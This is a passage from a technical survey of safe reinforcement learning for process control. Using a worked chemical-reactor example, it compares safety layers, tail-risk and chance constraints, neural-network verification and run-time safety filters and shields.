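A critic can also be used at run time. If it estimates that an action's risk exceeds a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce that risk, takes over. (CPO's recovery step, by contrast, changes the policy during training.) On the reactor, a threshold of 0.1 would correspond to a violation that is certain to occur in just under four hours, or to a 10% chance of an immediate one. The scheme depends on the critic being accurate in the states where recovery may be needed, which a good policy rarely visits.

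### A layer that corrects each action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted no violations at all during training, for systems such as data-centre cooling. Their *safety layer* sits after the policy and changes each action as little as possible to keep the predicted next measurement within its limit. Unlike HardNet's constraint, which an engineer writes down, this prediction comes from data. With one measurement x and one action u, it has the form

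predicted next x = x + g(x)u,

where a small network learns g. A formula then gives the corrected action directly.

On the reactor, training on random valve positions would give g ≈ −1, so the layer would predict x − u, while the actual next reading is 1.1x − u + w. At 14 °C with u = 0, the layer predicts 14 °C and leaves the action unchanged, but the temperature rises to 15.4 °C even without a disturbance. The model has no term for change that happens regardless of the action, and this change is what makes the reactor dangerous.

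A safety margin can make up for this. If the engineer gives the layer a limit of 8 °C instead of 15 °C, it requires u ≥ x − 8. At 9 °C, for example, it changes a proposed u = 0 to u = 1. This rule keeps the reactor within the invariant set of ±10 °C for every allowed disturbance. But to choose 8 rather than 9, the engineer must know the growth factor and the disturbance bound, which HardNet's constraint also required.

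Dalal and colleagues prove that their formula gives the smallest correction, assuming that the learned model is right, a safe action exists and at most one limit is active at a time. In four simulated tasks with balls and spaceships, they observed no violations in any of ten training runs per task, while penalties in the reward left many violations. They added small margins to allow for inertia.

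The safety layer needs data before it can prevent violations. For each task, Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode whenever it crossed a limit. Collecting data this way on a real reactor would cause repeated trips. They also found that holding one random action for a whole episode made the model's predictions more accurate, but drawing a new action at every step produced better protection. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that such a layer is safe.

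ATACOM, a safety layer from robotics, uses equations for the plant and its limits to compensate for change that happens regardless of the action. It originally also slowed movements away from a limit, which made learning slower. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and state that the safety guarantee still holds if the model and constraints are perfect. That assumption is hard to defend when the constraint is learned from data, as in an earlier extension that uses a cautious estimate of it. Filters built on a verified model are a form of run-time protection, however the policy was trained.

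### Limiting the bad days

The reactor described earlier, which spends 100 minutes above its limit on one day in 100, meets an average budget of one minute a day. Tail-risk constraints restrict the worst runs instead of the average. For example, one might allow at most a 2% chance of spending more than ten minutes of a day above the limit.

*Value-at-risk* is the amount that the daily total exceeds with at most the stated probability. The reactor in the example meets the limit on this measure because only 1% of its days are bad. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average daily total over the worst 2% of days. The reactor's CVaR is 50 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

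Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter test that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that the total is at least k above its mean is at most

σ²/(σ² + k²),

whatever the shape of the distribution. The example reactor has a mean of 1 minute and a standard deviation of about 10, so the bound on exceeding ten minutes is 55%, and it fails. With the same mean, it would pass only if the standard deviation were at most 1.3 minutes.

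The quantity in this test is easier to estimate than the 2% CVaR because every run with some cost contributes to it. With 1,000 runs, the CVaR depends on only 20. The advantage disappears if most runs have no cost, as with a reactor that incurs a cost only when its temperature deviates by more than 15 °C. An engineer could assign a cost to smaller deviations too, but the constraint would then apply to a different quantity.

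Tangri and Calliess build the test into a CPO-style method called Canary. The table shows how often each method exceeded its cost limit in the second half of training, averaged over 30 seeds. The target was at most 2%. PPO has no constraint, and CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO that limits CVaR.

| Task | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery budget | 69.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
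| Reaching a goal past hazards | 51.2% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Crossing an icy lake | 30.8% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Canary met the target on average in all three tasks, although 13% of its seeds missed the target in each of the last two. It was also overcautious, with a reward of 81 on the walking task, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO.

The method has a theorem similar to CPO's. Its bound also has (1 − γ)² in the denominator and ignores estimation error. The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite, so their good results are only empirical. When an update can't satisfy both the tail limit and the limit on the mean, Canary reduces the tail or the mean, whichever takes priority. Tangri and Calliess state that no type of update guarantees the tail constraint.

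A common shortcut is to assume that the total cost follows a normal distribution. On the walking task, this assumption predicted violations in roughly one run in a billion, but the observed rate was one in 500.

### Chance constraints with backoffs

Process engineers often prefer to limit the probability of a violation directly. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) consider constraints in expectation inadequate for safety-critical plants because, very roughly, they allow violations half the time. That criticism applies to a limit on the average temperature, since about half the readings may be above 15 °C if the average is allowed to equal 15 °C. A limit on the average number of minutes above 15 °C is stricter, but it is still a constraint in expectation.

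Their method requires every limit to hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. It uses *backoffs*, margins that tighten the limits during training. The program simulates many runs and sets each initial backoff to the gap between the average value and a high percentile. It then trains the policy with penalties at the tightened limits, counts the simulated runs without any violation, and adjusts the backoffs until the share of such runs is just high enough to meet the required probability.

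The idea resembles tube MPC, but the margin comes from simulated variation instead of the worst case. Under the rule u = 0.5x with independent, uniform disturbances, the reactor is less than about 1.6 °C above its average temperature in 99% of minutes, compared with the worst-case margin of 2.5 °C. Keeping the reactor within the limit for a whole day requires a larger backoff than for a single minute, and a backoff that is too large can leave no feasible policy. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) handles plants with several limits by giving each its own probability constraint and backing off from each limit.

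This theorem concerns the final test and is more useful than CPO's. If the simulated runs are independent, an exact statistical interval gives a lower bound on the true probability of a safe run from the share of runs that were safe. For the reactor, 459 one-day runs without a violation give 99% confidence that the chance of a violation is at most 1% a day. Showing that the rate is within the highest that SIL 1 allows would take about 19,200 such runs, which is still feasible in a simulator.

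The confidence level applies to one policy tested on fresh runs. If the program tests 30 sets of backoffs at 99% confidence and keeps one that passes, the chance that at least one inadequate policy passed can be as high as 30%. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs solves this problem. More seriously, the result holds only for the simulator and the disturbances it draws.

### Results at a budget near zero

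OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the field's first widely used set of tests. In its 18 simulated tasks, robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes every episode. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final reward, the final cost and the average cost over all of training, since a method can end up safe after thousands of violations. To their surprise, CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods, the reverse of the 2017 result. Rankings from a few robot tasks are evidently a poor guide to how methods will rank on a plant.

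Many tests on Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium, allow a cost of 25 per episode. Wagner and colleagues object that no allowance makes sense when each violation is a catastrophe, and they set the limit to zero. They also explain why CPO becomes overcautious at that limit. If the reactor's hotter mode is dangerous only because the policy controls it badly, the quickest way to reduce cost is still to avoid that mode. CPO's recovery steps can therefore lead the policy to abandon the mode before learning to run it safely.

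SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, 75% in the main tests. If the current cost is 4 and the best reachable cost is 3.2, the next policy must reach 3.4, which leaves some room to improve reward. On plants with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version provably converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward at that cost. This theorem does not cover the tested program, which uses sampled gradients and neural networks.

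The table gives results for two driving tasks at a budget of zero, averaged over five seeds. Episodes with a violation count as zero in the reward.

| Method | Circle: episodes without violation | Circle: reward | Goal: episodes without violation | Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 1.4 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 75% | 0.23 |
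| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 45% | 1.2 |

On the harder goal task, SB-TRPO violated a limit in a third of its episodes. CPO was safer but earned a negative reward, so it failed at the task. Raising the budget of the competing methods to 15 made them less safe on the easier tasks without improving reward much. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all these methods, and recommend adding safeguards during operation. They assume training takes place where violations do no harm.

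Hao and colleagues report lower rates on their versions of four goal tasks. In the last tenth of training, their method violated a limit in 0.48% of episodes with the car, 0.30% with a four-legged robot, 4.5% with a racing car and 4.9% with a simple point robot. CPO's rate with the car was 47%. The two studies used different settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Even 0.48% is about one episode in 200, which would mean a violation roughly every seven months if an episode were a day of reactor operation.

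### What the constraint is worth

The best argument for constrained RL is that it can greatly reduce violations without requiring an analysable model. In the tests by Tangri and Calliess, standard RL exceeded the cost limit in 31% to 69% of runs, while CPO, a constrained method, exceeded it in 3% to 6%. However, another constrained method, which adjusted a penalty on CVaR, did slightly worse than standard RL on the icy lake, exceeding the limit in 35% of runs.

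An expected-cost budget is also the right form for some requirements. The harm from valve wear, energy use and cooling water use depends on the total, so lower levels on one day can offset higher levels on another. For these, the CMDP constraint matches the plant's requirement, and its guarantees, where they hold, apply to that requirement.

For temperature, the benefit depends on the layers outside the controller. In the earlier example, a learned controller pushed the reactor to its trip point 3.65 times a year, which led to a hazardous event about once in 30 years. If constrained training cut those demands to a tenth, the same formula gives one event in 150 years. An engineer can claim that improvement only after measuring the demand rate on the real plant, because none of the theorems above gives that rate.

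## Proving limits for a trained network

Neither standard nor constrained RL puts a bound on the reactor's temperature, but an engineer can look for one after training. A frozen policy is a fixed formula, so a computer can check it over a whole range of temperatures, not just those reached in a test run. The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained, although some training methods make it much quicker to find.

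### Two units, checked by hand

Many policy networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose training on the reactor produced a network with one input and two such units:

u = 0.8 ReLU(x + 4) − 0.8 ReLU(x − 4) − 3.2

Within 4 °C of the setpoint, the network follows the proportional rule u = 0.8x. At higher temperatures, its output stays at 3.2. The valve clips the output to between −2 and 2, so 3.2 means full cooling.

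To keep the reactor within 10 °C of its setpoint, the policy must satisfy u ≥ 1.1x − 9. For x between 8 and 10 °C, the required u is at most 2, so clipping u cannot make a policy that meets this condition violate it.

The simplest way to check the condition is *interval propagation*, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network instead of a single number. For x between 8 and 10, the first unit outputs between 12 and 14 and the second between 4 and 6. The lower bound on the network's output is therefore 0.8 × 12 − 0.8 × 6 − 3.2 = 1.6. The reactor needs 2 at 10 °C, so the check fails even though the policy is safe. The bound is loose because it combines the first unit's output at 8 °C with the second unit's output at 10 °C, and the reactor cannot be at both temperatures.

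Splitting the range reduces this error:

| Range | First unit, lowest | Second unit, highest | Lower bound on u | Most cooling required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 °C | 12 | 6 | 1.6 | 2 | undecided |
| 8 to 9 °C | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | proved |
| 9 to 10 °C | 13 | 6 | 2.4 | 2 | proved |

When the reactor is within about 6.4 °C of the setpoint, any valve position is safe. One more interval covers the temperatures from there to 8 °C, and another covers the cold side, where both units output 0 and the bound is exact. These four intervals prove that the policy keeps the reactor within 10 °C of the setpoint indefinitely, for every disturbance in the assumed range.

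Suppose training had given the second unit a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.8. At 10 °C the output would be 1.4, which is too little cooling, so no amount of splitting would produce a proof, and the verifier would return 10 °C as a counterexample. Simulated runs from the setpoint would never reveal this fault, because both versions keep the reactor within 1.43 °C of the setpoint in such runs and the two are identical up to 4 °C.

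This procedure of bounding, then splitting whatever remains undecided, is called *branch and bound*. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses it to find which action a network takes in each region of the state space. If the bounds on an output lie on both sides of zero, the action is still unknown and the program splits that region again.

*Linear bound propagation* gives tighter bounds with fewer splits by keeping each unit's output as a formula in x. Between 8 and 10 °C, the two units output x + 4 and x − 4, so x cancels and the bound is exactly 3.2 without any splitting. A unit that switches on partway through the range has no single linear formula, so the verifier either encloses its output between two straight lines or treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. With n such units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which makes large networks hard to verify.

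### How large a network a verifier can handle

The best verifiers now settle some checks that were infeasible a few years ago. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One set of 186 checks covers ACAS Xu, a group of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units each. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per check, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

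The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties posed for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though those properties cover only small changes to particular images. It settled 38 of 60 hard checks on much smaller classifiers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how wide the input range is and how many units switch within it. The policies in the polymerisation study had about 100 hidden units, so bounding the output of a process controller is often feasible.

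The verifier can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another tool had 94. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a written proof that a separate program could check whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the controller's computer rounds. On the reactor, the largest invariant set requires exactly full cooling at 10 °C, so even a tiny rounding error could invalidate the proof. Proving that the slightly smaller set of ±9.5 °C is invariant leaves a margin for rounding, because that set requires at most 1.95 units of cooling.

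### Following the loop step by step

Checking the output was enough for the reactor because its invariant set was already known. For a plant without a known invariant set, *closed-loop reachability* starts from a set of initial states, bounds the policy's actions, and calculates a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each step and checks that none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region.

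Interval arithmetic can make a safe controller look dangerous because it treats x and u as unrelated, which allows the hottest reactor to receive the least cooling. Suppose the reactor starts within 2 °C of its setpoint under the first two-unit policy. The true next deviation is 0.3x + w, which is at most 1.6 °C. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4.8 °C instead, and over the following three minutes its bounds rise to 8.3, 12.1 and then 16.3 °C, which is past the limit. Reachability tools therefore use sets that record how the action depends on the state.

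A finite calculation can sometimes prove safety for all time. Here the exact set shrinks from ±2 to ±1.6 °C, so ±2 °C is an invariant set. Without this kind of test, the proof covers only the time horizon used in the calculation. Bacci uses such a test to verify policies over unbounded time.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four reachability tools on 12 simulated control problems. The largest problem had 12 states, and no controller had more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results.

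| Problem | States | Hidden layers | Horizon | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 × 20 units | 5 s, 50 steps | 0.1 to 3.2 s, all four tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | 135 s and 412 s, two tools |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | 2.3 to 33 s, all four tools |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | 33 s and 3,466 s, two tools |
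| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | not proved for the full starting set |

The two times for the quadrotor come from different tools running on the same hardware. The slower tool, CROWN-Reach, had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. A third tool completed a proof only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. The docking controller looks safe in simulations, but the problem remains unsolved because the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance from the target.

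Proofs over many short steps are also difficult, because each step adds a little error to the sets. The proof for a cart balancing a pole needed 500 steps, and the only tool to complete it started from a set reduced to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

These results do not transfer easily to a process plant. At one step a minute, 50 steps cover less than an hour of the reactor's operation. The benchmarks also contain very little disturbance. A unicycle model includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001, and the tools fixed the pilot's choices in advance when they analysed an aircraft encounter. The reactor's disturbance, by contrast, uses up half of the available cooling.

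### Training a policy that is easy to check

The training method can greatly affect how long verification takes. For the robot in the table, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary RL and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. An engineer who plans to verify a policy should therefore consider verification time when choosing a training method.

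*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) goes further by forcing the network to be linear in a buffer zone next to the limit. If the reactor policy were linear from 8 to 10 °C, checking the requirement at those two temperatures would prove that it holds across the whole range, because the requirement is also linear. With several state variables, the check must cover every corner of the buffer, and a box-shaped buffer in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners.

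The method needs only a simulator it can query and an estimate of how far the plant departs from linear behaviour. But its proof assumes a plant with no random disturbance and a simulator that matches it exactly. It also requires the action to directly affect the quantity being limited. In a real reactor, the valve changes the jacket temperature, which then changes the reactor temperature, so the method would need modification.

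### Certificates found by counterexample

A program can search for a function that proves safety for all time, instead of following the plant step by step. Such a function B, called a *barrier certificate*, is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state. If B is at most 0 now, it must also be at most 0 at the next step. A plant that begins at a starting state therefore never reaches an unsafe one.

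The search alternates between guessing and checking. Suppose the first guess for the reactor is B = |x| − 12. A solver looks for a state and a disturbance that break one of the conditions and finds x = 12 with w = 1. Even with full cooling, the next reading is 12.2 °C, so B becomes positive. The program adds this counterexample to its data and tries B = |x| − 9. From 9 °C, the worst next reading is 8.9 °C. The solver finds no counterexample anywhere, which proves the certificate for starting temperatures within 9 °C of the setpoint.

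In the published methods, B is usually a neural network that the program retrains on the counterexamples. The same loop can find Lyapunov functions, and can train the policy at the same time. The loop gives a proof only if the solver covers every state in the region, not just a large sample of them.

Building some conditions into the network can reduce the work of verification. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks designed to be positive away from the target, so the solver does not have to check that property. It also enlarges the certified region without retraining. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) handles bounded disturbances and reports results on six simulated systems, but it also reports that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly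 with the number of states.

The VNN-COMP results suggest that formal verification can handle small control tasks. One set of checks tests whether a learned certificate holds at every state in a bounded region, for tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 checks, proving six and refuting six. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that formal verification is hard to scale to higher dimensions and that, on its 12-dimensional system, even a non-exhaustive search for violations did not work as a check.

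All of these methods need a model of the plant. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to learn the model and the certificate together. It modelled the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error band with each prediction. The method started from a policy known to be safe near the target and collected data only where a Lyapunov function would decrease for every plant within the error band. The new data narrowed the band, which enlarged the region the method could certify.

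They demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. The guarantee holds with high probability if the plant is as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. The method checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for the pendulum but 10²⁴ for a plant with 12 state variables.

### SMC-ES and statistical certificates

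Sampling avoids the problem of dimension by giving up exhaustive coverage. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines a random search for policies with repeated statistical tests. The program trains a policy on a small collection of scenarios, then draws new ones from the simulator. If a new scenario causes a failure, the program adds it to the collection and trains again. It stops when a policy passes well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row.

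The evidence is statistical, although the paper calls the result "formally verified". The certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the simulator would violate the specification. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that its simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. If a scenario were one day of reactor operation, a 1% failure rate would be far too high for SIL 1. The 99% confidence also applies to only one round of testing, and repeated rounds weaken it, as they do when a program tests many sets of backoffs.

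Even so, this test is stricter than most policies face. Curcio and colleagues applied it to 25 publicly available policies trained by standard methods, and six passed, although the test checked only whether the simulated robots stayed in healthy states. Their own method produced passing policies for every robot they tried, including the humanoid, which has far more states than the reachability tools can handle. The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card. The policies also passed when retrained and tested with 1% noise on sensors and actuators. Curcio and colleagues leave testing on physical robots for future work.

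### What voids the proof

The proof for the two-unit policy applies only to those exact weights. Changing the second unit's weight from 0.8 to 1.1 made the policy unsafe at 10 °C, so a retrained policy needs a new proof, even if its scores are the same.

The proof also applies only to the plant described by the equation. If the growth factor is 1.12 instead of 1.1, the invariant set shrinks to 8.3 °C, as shown earlier, and the proof for 10 °C no longer holds. A verifier can allow for an uncertain factor by treating it as a range, but the certified set is then smaller. In one set of VNN-COMP checks, a small neural network replaces the equations of a quadrotor, so a proof applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the quadrotor.

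Verification results can also depend on how the model treats timing. In a comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool assumed continuous updates and found a violation for the same network and pendulum.

A proof can account for sensor error if the verifier checks the policy over every reading that a given temperature might produce. The first two-unit policy applies full cooling whenever the reading is at least 2.5 °C above the setpoint, so the reactor would stay within 10 °C of the setpoint even if the sensor always read 7.5 °C too low. But if the sensor sticks at the setpoint, the policy outputs 0 whatever the real temperature is, and the reactor can run away as it would with no controller.

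## Filtering a learned controller's actions at run time

A proof about a trained network no longer applies when the weights change. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking each action just before it reaches the valve. It passes actions that keep the plant inside an invariant set and replaces the others. The proof therefore concerns only the filter and the plant, and the policy can be any network.

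### The filter on the reactor

The reactor stays within 10 °C of its setpoint if every action satisfies

1.1x − 9 ≤ u ≤ 1.1x + 9.

The filter checks these two conditions each minute. If the policy's action breaks one, the filter moves it to the nearest value that doesn't.

If the reactor is at 9 °C and the policy proposes u = 0.2, the worst disturbance would take the temperature to 9.9 − 0.2 + 1 = 10.7 °C, from which no controller can guarantee recovery. The first condition requires u to be at least 0.9, so the filter raises u to 0.9, and the next reading is at most 10 °C. At 5 °C the condition is u ≥ −3.5, which every valve position satisfies, so the filter changes nothing.

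With the filter, even an untrained policy can set the valves at random on the real plant and stay within the 10 °C bound, provided the equation and the disturbance bound are right.

A filter doesn't correct a bad policy. If the policy gets stuck at u = −2, the reactor warms until the filter starts to act, at about 6.4 °C. From then on the filter applies u = 1.1x − 9, so every later reading is 9 + w, between 8 and 10 °C. The product may be ruined, and the reactor stays in the range where a model error does the most harm. If the growth factor is actually 1.12, then even with the filter working as designed, a steady disturbance of +1 takes the reactor from 10 °C to above the limit in 13 minutes.

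Sensor errors are easier to allow for. If the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C, the filter treats a reading of 9 °C as 9.5 °C and requires u to be at least 1.45.

### Shields computed from a finite model

For most plants, nobody can write the filter's conditions by hand. A *shield* is a filter that a program computes in advance from a finite-state model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats this computation as a game in which the environment responds to each action with the worst outcome the model allows.

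On the reactor, an engineer could divide the range from −15 to 15 °C into 30 cells of 1 °C and allow five valve positions: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The program then works backwards from the limit:

1. It marks everything beyond ±15 °C as unsafe.
2. It marks every cell from which the worst case reaches the marked region whatever the valve does. From the cell between 14 and 15 °C, even full cooling can give a next reading of 15.5 °C, so the program marks that cell and its mirror image on the cold side.
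3. It repeats the second step with the larger marked region. The cell between 13 and 14 °C can lead to 14.4 °C, so it goes next.
4. After five rounds nothing changes. The cell between 9 and 10 °C leads to 10 °C at worst, so it stays unmarked.

The unmarked cells cover exactly ±10 °C. For each of them, the program stores the valve positions that can't lead into the marked region:

| Temperature | Valve positions allowed |
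|---|---|
| 9 to 10 °C | 2 |
| 8 to 9 °C | 1, 2 |
| 7 to 8 °C | 0, 1, 2 |
| 6 to 7 °C | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 to 6 °C | all five |

At run time the shield only has to look up a row in the table. The table is sometimes more cautious than necessary. At 9.2 °C, for example, a cooling action of 1.12 would be enough, but the table allows only 2. With cells of 3 °C, the same computation would certify only ±9 °C.

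The work of computing a shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the number of cells in the model grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports shields for models with billions of states, which is about nine variables with ten intervals each. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety makes the model much smaller.

A worst-case shield may block every action on a plant where rare events can always cause a violation. A *probabilistic shield* blocks an action only if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps would exceed a threshold ε, even if the safest possible actions followed. Suppose the reactor is at 14.6 °C and w is uniform between −1 and 1. Under full cooling, the next reading has a 3% chance of exceeding 15 °C. A probabilistic shield with a one-minute horizon and ε = 5% would allow full cooling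 here, while the worst-case shield allows no action above 10 °C. As explained earlier, such a threshold doesn't bound the risk over a whole run.

In one of the article's demonstrations, a simulated drone delivers a package in wind that has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course on each move. With shield thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield. With a threshold of zero, it took the long way round a building and earned a lower reward.

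### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Each action must keep h from falling too fast. In discrete time, for every allowed disturbance, the condition is

h(x′) ≥ κh(x),

with κ between 0 and 1. For the reactor, h can be the distance to the edge of the invariant set, 10 − |x|. On the hot side the condition becomes

u ≥ 1.1x − 9 + κ(10 − x).

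With κ = 0 this is the filter above. With κ = 0.5 the distance to the edge can shrink by at most half each minute. The filter then requires an action of at least 1.4 at 9 °C, and at least −1 at 5 °C, where the first filter did not intervene. With a larger κ, the filter corrects earlier and intervenes more often. If κ is above 0.9, the condition cannot be met at the setpoint, because the disturbance alone can move the temperature by 1 °C.

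Not every such function works. With h = 15 − |x|, for example, the filter would fail at 15 °C in the same way as HardNet's constraint.

If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, the condition is also linear in the action, so the filter can quickly find the closest allowed action by quadratic programming. Finding h is the hard part, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the effort required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

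### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive safety filter extends a small invariant set by planning, as MPC does, but its objective is to stay close to the policy's proposal:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. An optimiser looks for a plan that respects the limits, ends in a terminal set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposal.
3. The filter applies the first action and stores the rest of the plan.
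4. If the optimiser finds no plan at the next step, the filter applies the next stored action. It keeps following the stored plan until the optimiser succeeds again or the plant reaches the terminal set.

A valid plan therefore always exists, by the same argument that gives MPC its recursive feasibility. In both cases, the argument fails if the predictions ignore disturbances. Suppose the filter plans ten minutes ahead, assumes no disturbance (w = 0) and uses a terminal set of ±4 °C. The reactor is at 12 °C and the policy proposes no cooling. The filter predicts 13.2 °C for the next minute and 3.97 °C after nine further minutes of full cooling, so it accepts the action. If the disturbance is actually +1, the next readings are 14.2, 14.62 and 15.08 °C. The reactor exceeds its limit even though the filter applies full cooling from the second minute on. A tube-based filter would have no valid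 plan at 12 °C, so it would have kept the reactor from reaching that temperature.

Krasowski and colleagues also note that some published predictive filters model the plant with a Gaussian process. These filters cannot give an absolute guarantee, because the model's error band holds only with a stated probability.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A simpler filter uses no optimiser. It lets the policy act only if a fallback controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

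The reactor's fallback could be u = 0.5x, clipped at the valve's limits, and a rescue could mean returning to within 4 °C of the setpoint. If the reactor is at 7 °C and the policy proposes 0.2, the worst next reading is 8.5 °C. From there, the fallback needs 15 minutes to bring the reactor back within 4 °C against a steady disturbance of +1. A filter that simulates 20 minutes ahead therefore accepts the action, while one that simulates 10 minutes rejects it, even though 8.5 °C is well inside the invariant set. A longer simulation takes more computing but lets the filter accept more of the policy's actions.

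Goodall uses this scheme on plants whose equations are unknown. A Gaussian process learns the plant from data, and the fallback is a linear controller designed by LQR. At each step the method checks that, with high probability, the fallback could bring the plant back to a known invariant set within N steps while staying within the limits.

The permitted risk for a run is the sum of the permitted risks at each step, so the theorem can also cover an endless run if the per-step risks shrink fast enough. For example, a risk of 0.5% on the first day, halved every day after that, adds up to 1%. By day 20 the permitted daily risk is about one in 100 million, so the policy gets less and less freedom unless the model improves just as quickly.

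I would not take "unknown" too literally here.

The theorem takes as given the fallback and an invariant set that holds on the real plant for every allowed disturbance. The Gaussian process adds knowledge of how far outside that set the policy can safely go.

### Learning the barrier as well

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the model and the barrier function h. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and another network learns h from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. An MPC controller then samples many plans and discards those in which the expected value of h falls below κ times its current value.

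This condition concerns an average, so single violations remain possible. The paper bounds the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps by

(v/(λ + v))^(λ+v) · e^λ,

where λ = κᴷh(x₀)/δ and v = (σ/δ)²(1 + κ² + κ⁴ + …), with K terms in the sum. Here σ² is a bound on the variance of h at each step, and δ is the furthest that h can fall below its expected value. If h can fall further, the bound gains an extra term.

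For the reactor, the condition holds with κ = 0.95, δ = 1 and σ² = 1/3 when the policy is u = 1.1x, clipped at the valve's limits, h = 10 − |x| and the disturbances are uniform. If the reactor starts at its setpoint, the bound is 0.8% over ten minutes and 97% over an hour, while the true probability is zero in both cases. An older bound that the paper improves on gives 2.7% and 99%.

The bound also requires the condition to hold on the real plant, but the controller enforces it only in the learned model. The labels must be correct as well. A thermometer with a threshold at 15 °C would label 12 °C as safe, although no controller can guarantee recovery from that temperature.

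| Filter | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield | Absolute | The model includes every outcome that can occur |
| Barrier function, bounded disturbance | Absolute | h is a valid barrier for the real plant |
| Predictive filter with a tube | Absolute | Model and disturbance bound are right |
| Probabilistic shield | At each step, risk at most ε over the next h steps if the safest actions follow | The probabilities are right |
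| Goodall's recovery shield | Risk at most ε over the run | Given fallback and invariant set, calibrated Gaussian process |
| Learned barrier of Kaypak and colleagues | Bound on the risk over K steps | The barrier condition holds on the real plant |

### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

After a filter identifies which actions are safe, it still has to select one. Krasowski and colleagues sort 47 published methods by how they do this. Most of the applications they list are drones, cars, robots and power systems, and none is a chemical plant.

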